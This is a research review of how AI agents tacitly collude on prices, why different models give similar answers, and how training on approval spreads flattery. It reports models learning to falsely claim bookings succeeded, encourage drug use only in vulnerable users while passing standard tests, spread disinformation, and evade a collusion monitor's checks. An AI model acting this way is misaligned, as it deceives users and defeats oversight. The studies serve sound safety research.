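Keppo and colleagues also ran some of the pairings with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five times each, and report the same pattern. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, a patient and a short-sighted agent charged 2.00, and a pair with unequal data charged 2.09. All three prices are above the two-seller monopoly price of 1.925. At 2.31, the patient agents drove away so many buyers that each would have earned only about 0.24 per round, compared with 0.33 at a price of 2.00. The difference in patience made buyers better off, but it brought the sellers closer to the profit of a perfect cartel.

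### Models from different companies

None of those experiments paired language models from different companies. Lee did, using the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Lee turned reasoning off or set it to its minimum. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 rounds, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, ran each 20 times, and gave every seller the same instructions and the same information about past prices.

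When all four sellers used the same model, the average Δ was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's average was negative because of overpricing rather than competition. The GPT sellers' prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, so high that they lost customers and profit, and buyers did worse than they would have under a monopoly.

| Models in the market | Δ when mixed | Average Δ of the same models on their own |
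|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixing models alone made little difference. Δ averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. Lee attributes the pattern in the table largely to opening prices. Every Gemini seller in every run started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to start and end at higher prices.

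The market with all four models was the least collusive relative to its parts, but this is weak evidence that diversity protects buyers. None of the seven mixing effects is significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the four-model effect is significant on a secondary test. That market also included GPT-5 nano, which usually kept prices from settling. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with it, compared with 102 of 120 without it. Lee did not run a market with just the other three models, so GPT-5 nano's erratic pricing might explain the low prices just as well as diversity does.

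The model that held the price up earned less than its rival. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small gap gave DeepSeek a Δ of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Only three models colluded at all, and Gemini earned less than the other model in every pairing among them. Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm supports a high price and the others sell more by charging slightly less.

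These gaps lasted because Gemini sellers rarely responded to them. Once prices had settled, a Gemini seller lowered its price after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 in that round. Because retaliation was so rare, the high prices seem to have resulted more from sellers failing to try a profitable cut than from the threat of retaliation. But sellers responded to early undercuts with price cuts about half of the time, so deterrence may have played some part before prices settled.

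Lee's ranking is weak evidence about the companies' stronger models. GPT-5 nano's prices did not settle in any of the GPT-only runs, but two copies of the larger GPT-5-mini reached stable prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. Lee also expects the ranking to go out of date as the models change.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of language models from different companies in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. With two firms and two products, the firms can collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on a different product. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialization and market concentration exceeded their competitive levels.

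Pairs of identical models scored between 2.80 and 3.20 on average. Pairs of two different models from among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 2.93 and 3.60. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini divided the market more against each other than against copies of themselves. With 15 runs per pair, small differences mean little, but there is no sign that using different companies' models protected the market.

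### Does diversity break collusion?

Keppo and colleagues call collusion among AI agents fragile, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixing models from different companies did not reliably disrupt it. Most of this disagreement is explained by the kind of diversity each study tested. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by changing one agent's goal or the information it could see. Lee, like Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, changed which company made the model but kept the goal and information the same. Under those conditions, changing the company mattered only to the extent that the new model behaved differently, for example by starting at a higher price.

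Even giving the agents different goals may barely change their behaviour if the difference is small. Fish and colleagues modified the volume prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, without giving a discount factor. The average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.685, and price wars came up more often in the models' notes. Keppo and colleagues got a much larger effect by setting one agent's discount factor to zero, which few real companies would do.

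This matters for assistants because having different models sold by several companies is the kind of diversity that did least to prevent collusion. It would offer little protection if all the companies trained their models to bring users back. Companies that wanted different things from their users would be a better safeguard. The experiments probably understate how much turnover among sellers and models would destabilize collusion, though. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that studies of language models as sellers keep the same participants throughout a run, whereas real companies can enter a market, leave it or replace their model.

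### When two sellers share one model

Many sellers may use the same model. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) mathematically analyse a market in which two sellers take price recommendations from the same pretrained model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, which changes as its developer retrains it. Output fidelity measures how closely the model's recommendations follow that tendency. A user who wants reproducible answers would choose settings that raise fidelity.

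How consistently a model recommends the same price could affect which price retraining favours. Suppose the model recommends either 1.925 or 1.473 to each seller in the two-seller logit market. A seller charging 1.925 earns 0.34 if its rival does too, but only about 0.12 if the rival charges 1.473. A seller charging 1.473 earns 0.22 if its rival does too, and about 0.37 if the rival charges 1.925. If the recommendations match more than about 69% of the time, the high price earns more on average, so retraining the model on profits would make it recommend that price more often. Below 69%, retraining would favour the low price.

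Cao and Hu's model is more complex than this example, but it also has a threshold, which is set on output fidelity. Below the threshold, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, both competitive and collusive pricing are stable, and the language model's initial inclination determines which one the market reaches. If fidelity is perfect, the market reaches full collusion unless the language model starts out recommending only low prices. In the collusive case, the language model still occasionally recommends a low price, which would make the pattern harder to recognize from outside.

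Once the model favors high prices strongly enough, retraining it less often makes collusion more likely to last. Each update draws on a larger batch of results, so a run of chance outcomes is less likely to push the model back toward competition.

In the example, neither seller has to watch or threaten the other. Because they share a model, their high prices usually coincide, and the resulting profits make high prices look like good advice. Their shared origins thus produce something that looks like tacit collusion. Assistants built on one supplier's model could similarly converge on a persuasion tactic if it were more profitable when rival products used it too, which may not be true of flattery.

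### Written rules and fines

A company could instruct its pricing agent to avoid collusion. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That is barely above the cost of 1 and far below the competitive price, so a company would have a strong reason to delete the instruction.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion and market division had almost no benefit. The average score across their six pairs went from 3.10 to 3.02, and for two copies of GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. GPT-5 Mini therefore responded in opposite ways in the two studies. One possible reason is that an agent can easily comply with a ban on collusive prices by charging less, whereas specializing in one product can look like ordinary business. The prompts also differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

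External enforcement reduced collusion more than the written prohibition did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a separate program that monitored output and could issue warnings, impose fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, or suspend a firm. They reasoned that collusion is no longer profitable when the probability of a penalty, multiplied by its expected size, is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. With enforcement, the average score fell to 1.82, and severe collusion (a score of 4) occurred in under 6% of runs, compared with 44% with the written prohibition and 50% with no rule.

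However, the firms did not simply learn to compete. The program imposed 427 fines over 90 runs, nearly five per run. It also checked for high concentration and specialization, the two measures that determined the collusion score. An agent could therefore improve its score by responding to these checks, even if it found another way to keep profits high.

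## Why separately trained models already give similar answers

In the pricing experiments, replacing one company's model with another's did little to prevent collusion. The models may have been similar before they interacted in a market. Researchers have found similarities in exam answers, creative writing and simple games, but they disagree about how much of the similarity needs explaining.

### Agreeing on wrong answers

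Two good models will agree on most exam questions because both answer correctly, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random picks.

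Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. On Helm, accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, even if different companies had made them. Newer and better models may therefore be more alike than those in this study. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

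Models choose some wrong options more often than others, so two models are more likely to make the same mistake than if they guessed at random. Differences in difficulty can also make unrelated models look alike. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and have nothing else in common. If every question is equally hard, both will be right or both wrong on 58% of them. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, that figure rises to about 70%.

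Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards and allowed for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected. This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the question as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, even those looked unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. The 60% figure is therefore a sound measurement, but how much of it counts as excess depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models.

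### Similar answers to open questions

Most requests to an assistant have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and compared the embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

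Answers from different models had an average cosine similarity of 71% to 82%, depending on the pair, compared with 10% to 20% for answers to unrelated requests. These percentages do not measure how many words or ideas the answers shared. Some answers did share wording, such as the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used when describing a phone case. In the best-known example, the researchers asked for a metaphor about time and reported two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

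In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river but only 3% mentioned weaving. Among 15 other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the figures were 81% and 14%. There was no real second cluster, but the models had converged on a single idea even more than the original description implied. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because its answers were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

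Their objection to the baseline is more serious. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, and often a length and tone, so they will be rated far more similar than answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 70% to 72%, about the same as the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues reported for different models. The original study's pairs still exceeded 80% similarity two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. However, the original figure came from one model answering repeatedly, so it is weak evidence about different models.

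Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models they came from. On average, they came from about 8 of the 25 models. The count would be 1 if the models were completely distinct and about 22 if they were impossible to tell apart. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

The original study had no human answers for comparison, and people's answers may also be alike, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) avoided this problem by using answers that volunteers had written for an existing public dataset, and compared them with answers from 23 models to 390 requests in 13 languages.

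Answers from different models had an average similarity of 75.0%, compared with 65.7% for answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque, where people's answers were more alike. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all included a very small model that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English.

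The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues checked that neither length nor the choice of embedding explained why a single model repeats itself. They did not run those checks when comparing different models, so a shared preference for long, neatly organized replies could account for part of the gap.

After these corrections, it still seems likely that different companies' models resemble each other more than people resemble each other. The two-cluster account no longer holds, and comparing the scores of 71% to 82% with unrelated text greatly exaggerates the effect. The measured gap between models and people is about nine points, and it could shrink if the missing checks were run.

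### What makes the answers alike

One possible cause is the web text that companies use for pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether a model already tends towards certain answers before a company trains it to behave like an assistant. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model from Meta on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time or used a river, but the model still tended to compare time to a river.

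The researchers then added an example that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not use the comparison, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. It began to use the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies were added. Adding one example of the metaphor it already used most made that metaphor account for 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic.

Many researchers think later training contributes more. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that earlier work most consistently identifies post-training, the stages after pretraining, as the main reason models' answers lack variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Fortier and colleagues found instead that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and that preference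 training made them only slightly more similar.

Both accounts could be partly right. Pretraining could determine a model's most common answer, and later training could determine how often the model gives it. Which answer is most common matters more for similarity between companies' models. If one company's model always produced "time is a river" and another's always produced "time is a thief", both would be repetitive, but their answers would differ.

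Fortier and colleagues show that models' favourite answers come from pretraining. They did not vary the web text itself, so they do not show that overlapping text gives different companies' models the same favourites. Their preliminary analysis also found that a phrase's frequency in the training text could not by itself predict which answer would dominate. Models may also become alike without training on the same documents. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models' feedback on student essays with teachers' feedback. Requests for mechanical fixes made up 48% of the teachers' comments but 73% of the models'. If every model exaggerates whatever is most common in human writing, models trained on different samples of that writing could still converge.

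Similar architecture (the way a model's internal calculations are laid out) seems to matter less. Most assistants use a design called the Transformer. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared Transformers with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, at many points during pretraining. All three went through the same phases, as their predictions came to reflect longer and longer word sequences from the training text. Models evidently don't need the same architecture to learn similar things, though the study looked at word predictions, not advice or conversation.

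Kim and colleagues found that agreement on wrong answers was about 8 points higher between models that shared an architecture. But these models are often adaptations of the same pretrained model, so the architecture itself may not be the cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models' internal representations were more alike before training than after it. An untrained model cannot answer questions, so this result does little to explain why trained models give similar answers.

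Human ratings could make models alike if companies use the same ratings or hire different raters who have the same tastes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that raters prefer familiar text, so shared incentives could push companies toward the same safe answers.

Developers usually build reward models, which learn to predict those ratings, from existing language models. Reward models trained on the same ratings can still prefer different answers if they were built from different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same ratings. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama preferred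 "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical ratings. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed during training and became much smaller with about 100,000 comparisons or more. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen remained different from both after 100,000 comparisons. Shared ratings therefore make reward models more alike but don't remove the influence of the models they were built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on.

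Shared ratings can also spread preferences that the raters never had. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied superficial features of answers in widely used rating data. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices but −0.12 with human choices. Two companies that trained on the same public ratings could therefore reward the same quirk, even though people mildly disliked it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds that a few families of models wrote much of the text in popular public rating datasets, so reward models trained on them probably favour the style of those families. Large companies that collect their own ratings may avoid this.

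The clearest experiment concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models handled customer-service tasks. Every model has to use the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, so agreement on that step isn't evidence of a shared source. But some models also look up the reservation first, which is optional, and two models that share many such habits may have learned them from the same place.

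The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's task records. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of its habits to Claude's rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while their similarity to DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.64 to 0.59. If the Qwen model had only become better at the tasks, it should have moved closer to both. On a cruder measure that did not separate optional steps from necessary ones, its similarity to both models rose, which would have hidden the difference.

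Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most similar to Claude of 16 models from other companies. It matched Claude's optional tool choices slightly more often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did. Kimi and Claude also both responded to progress with words like "Excellent!" and "Perfect!" and offered emotional support, while GPT-5 was brief and procedural. The distillation experiment shows that training Kimi on Claude's outputs could produce this resemblance, but the resemblance does not prove that Moonshot did so. An earlier study, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), found signs of heavy distillation in most of the models it tested, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

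Of these causes, distillation has the strongest evidence, because researchers changed the training data and saw one model become more like another. Its contribution to the similarity between commercial assistants is harder to determine because their makers rarely publish their training data. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data and text written by other models as possible causes, but left the question open.

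### Similar by default or similar for a reward

These causes can all make models similar even when nobody benefits from the similarity. Models might also choose the same answer because they are rewarded for matching. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these two explanations. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on focal points, which are options that stand out so clearly that people expect each other to choose them. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

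The researchers put 12 questions to 301 people in the United States and to 16 language models. Each question asked for an example of something, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. There were three treatments:

- In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do.
- In the coordination treatment, participants earned a reward only if their answer matched that of another participant they could not contact.
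- In the divergence treatment, they earned it only if the two answers differed.

The experiment paired people with people and models with models. Each person took part in only one treatment, while every model answered each question 50 times per treatment, with no memory of its earlier answers. People could win a dollar, but the models' reward existed only in the prompt.

The agreement rate is the probability that two participants give the same answer:

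A = Σ pᵣqᵣ

Here pᵣ and qᵣ are the probabilities that the first and second participant give answer r. If one model answers Paris 60% of the time and Tokyo 40%, and another answers Paris 50% of the time and Rome 50%, their agreement rate is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

| Who is paired | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
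| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Different models agreed with each other more than twice as often as people did when they had no reason to match. A reward for matching raised agreement by 17 points for people and 16 for different models. The models therefore agreed more often than people under the reward mostly because their answers were already more alike.

However, that comparison may understate the models' response. The coordination and divergence prompts included an instruction to think thoroughly, but the picking prompt did not. When the researchers added this instruction to the picking prompt and reran it with 14 of the models, agreement between different models fell to 26%. Compared with that baseline, the reward roughly doubled their agreement.

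The models also changed their answers when they were rewarded for matching, so they were not just repeating their favourites. When asked for a positive number, they chose 1 6% of the time in the picking treatment but 79% of the time when matching was rewarded. The letter E rose from their fifth most common choice to about half of all answers. In their written reasoning, models often considered what the other participant would choose or which option stood out. Not every model responded sensibly. Claude 4 Sonnet matched its own copies less often when matching was rewarded, and Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself over 90% of the time even when it was supposed to differ.

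Copies struggled to differ because their reasoning often led to the same obscure answer. They could produce other answers, and when the researchers had models list up to 100 valid options and then choose one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but people were still better at differing. Giving the models the ages, jobs and other characteristics of real participants did not close the gap either. Using different models helped much more, cutting agreement from 27% to 8%.

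Agreement in the picking treatment is a baseline that any of the causes above could produce. The additional agreement in the coordination treatment is closer to mutual adjustment, since each model's answer depends on its prediction of the other's choice. Unlike a price war, this requires no threats or knowledge of the other's past moves, so AI companies' limited view of each other would not rule it out. But each model was told in its prompt that matching would be rewarded, and an assistant talking to a customer normally has no such instruction. Its maker might gain more by standing out, for example by offering franker advice than its rivals.

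### Similar answers and similar persuasion

None of these experiments measured whether an answer changed what a person believed or did. Two models that name the same city or pick the same wrong exam answer might still treat users quite differently. In the customer-service tasks, for example, GPT-5 could complete the same exchange as Claude without the cheering.

Embedding scores are also a poor guide to persuasion. If one assistant calls a business plan brilliant and another calls it reckless, their replies could score as similar because both discuss the same plan in a similar style. An assistant that flatters a novelist and one that flatters a programmer could score as very different, although they use the same tactic. To find out whether assistants share a tactic, researchers have to measure how often each one uses it, for example by counting the share of bad plans that each assistant praises.

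## What training on user approval and attention teaches a model

Suppose one company's assistant praises 20% of the bad plans users bring to it, and another company's praises 1%. If users everywhere like praise and each company trains on its own users' approval, this shared incentive should lead both assistants to flatter users most of the time.

### How approval spreads a habit

In one basic training method, a company keeps only the replies users approved of and trains the next version of its assistant to imitate them. Suppose users approve of 80% of flattering replies and 60% of other replies. If 20 out of 100 replies are flattering, users approve of 16 of those and 48 of the others. Flattery then makes up 16 of the 64 kept replies, so the next version flatters 25% of the time, although nobody at the company asked for flattery.

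Each round multiplies the odds of flattery (flattering replies divided by other replies) by 80/60. The assistant that started at 20% passes 90% after 13 rounds, while the one that started at 1% takes 24. In this simple case, both assistants end up flattering users almost every time, and the starting point affects only how long that takes.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. When each kept reply passes its traits on unchanged, the equation is:

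change in T = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here s is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if not, T is the average of s, w is 1 if the company keeps the reply and 0 if not, and w̄ is the share of replies it keeps. In the example, the covariance is 0.16 − 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.032. Dividing by 0.64 gives 0.05, the rise in T from 20% to 25%.

The equation contains only a covariance, so a trait can spread without causing any approval. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this in a small simulation where the reward depended on the quality of an action, and a separate trait tended to accompany quality. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with the reward and less common when the correlation was negative. An assistant could become more flattering in the same way if its most thorough replies were also its most flattering.

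### When separate training runs would end up apart

Companies train their models for a limited time. If both of the companies above stopped after ten rounds, one assistant would flatter 82% of the time and the other 15%. Both assistants would be moving in the same direction, but a user who tried both would notice a large difference.

Separately developed assistants could also end up with different tactics if several worked equally well. Suppose users approve of flattery and guilt trips at the same rate, and one assistant starts out flattering 20 times as often as it uses guilt trips. Training raises both habits at the same pace, so flattery stays 20 times as common. An assistant that started with the opposite mix would end up relying on guilt trips. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses "rich-get-richer dynamics" to describe how an early advantage can grow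 during reinforcement learning.

Training on user approval cannot reinforce a tactic that the assistant never tries. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out, exploration determines which behaviour the reward evaluates. Models are likely to try flattery, because their pretraining text contains plenty of it.

Approval from different users can train assistants into opposite habits. Programmers who want to find bugs, for example, might approve of 50% of flattering replies and 60% of other replies. After ten rounds, an assistant that began by flattering them 20% of the time would do so about 4% of the time. The choice of reward signal also matters, since a reply that earns a thumbs-up may not bring the user back the next day, and a company that also rewards accuracy will penalize praise it can show to be false.

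Models trained from the same starting point can diverge when they have no common outside reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order, and let it rate its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some versions claimed human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the runs used two wordings of the request for a rating.

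### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a training loop much like the one above. Their model talked to users, who rated each conversation. The researchers picked out the especially good and especially bad conversations, trained the model to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones, and repeated the cycle with the new version. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training.

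The users were language models playing a part. Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected feedback to reward the wrong thing.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage the desire and leave out the risks |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
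| Advice about a risky first step, such as trying smoking | Taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues had expected safety training to make it harder to find with their method, which relied on random variation in the model's replies, because safety training often discouraged the best-rewarded replies.

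Most people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged a drug habit, so the researchers also tested the therapy setting with a mix of users. They described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent, and only the first, vulnerable group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

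Tests with an average user can easily miss a tactic like this. A tester who opened 30 accounts with randomly chosen personalities would have only about a 45% chance of including anyone from a 2% minority. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and its scores did not differ from the original model's. Two companies could therefore train the same targeted tactic into their assistants without either noticing it in its own product or the other's.

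The attempted fixes worked poorly. The researchers made safety examples up to 75% of the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch.

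Google's Gemma-2 models also became more harmful under this training. This supports the shared-incentives route, because two companies' models responded to the same feedback in broadly the same way. But the feedback came from simulated users designed to reward these tactics, and the researchers describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment shows how models respond to such users but doesn't measure how common those users are.

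Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid worker who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters in general. When the feedback comes from users, the model can pick up clues about each person and adapt. Training on paid workers' ratings should therefore push assistants towards a few widely effective habits, whereas training on user feedback could produce assistants that share a general approach but treat each user differently.

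### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case involving real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to roll back three days later. OpenAI said the assistant flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The thumbs-up signal was one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release.

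Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. The explanation suggests that the balance between rewards matters as much as what users like. Users already liked agreeable answers before April, but a stronger reward signal had been counteracting that preference. Another company could avoid the problem by giving the same kind of data less weight.

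### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Companies also train models to win over an audience, for instance by writing advertisements. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

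For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred, as in the arithmetic example above. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each person had thought.

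El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. In these results for text feedback, a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the contests.

| Task and model | Gain | Harmful messages before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
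| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harm: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harm: 1.0% to 1.4% |

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain*, the source of its best-known figures, sometimes pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another. For example, it lists a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from training with text feedback.

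Relative increases can also make small changes look dramatic. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, but in a test of 1,024 products, that was an increase from about 9 misleading pitches to 13. Qwen's social media disinformation rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49. In one of those posts, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The two models moved in the same direction on four of the five measures. The fifth, social media disinformation, rose for Qwen and fell for Llama, but it was the only measure on which the models became much more alike. The gap between them shrank from about 6 percentage points to less than 1. On election disinformation and populism, both models got worse and the gap between them grew slightly. Whether two assistants move in the same direction is therefore poor evidence of whether they are converging. With only two models, the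 narrowing on social media could easily be a coincidence.

The audience made a large difference. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biography. Populism and misrepresentation rose again in both models under both training methods, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harm fell slightly. For Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, election disinformation had risen by 22% with the first audience but fell by 12% with the second. Because describing the same sort of simulated public differently can reverse a result, two companies with different customers may well see different tactics emerge.

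In one check, real people compared sales pitches from the original Llama with pitches from the version trained on text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), which is close to its result with the simulated audience. The check does not show that the misleading claims caused this preference. People might also rate a pitch differently after buying the product and finding that it did not match its description.

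Despite the competitive framing, each model learned from contests between two of its own drafts, not against a rival company's model. The changes therefore came from the audience's preferences rather than from the models adjusting to each other. How rivalry between companies affects manipulation is a separate question.

### Training a model only to change minds

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at which tactics become more common and why. It used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror to convict. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had made something up.

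The prosecutors were Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. After each turn, the juror stated its probability of convicting. The reward was:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

Here μ₀ is the juror's probability at the start, μ₃ is its probability after the third turn, and f is a score for using the correct format. The formula does not depend on whether the argument was true.

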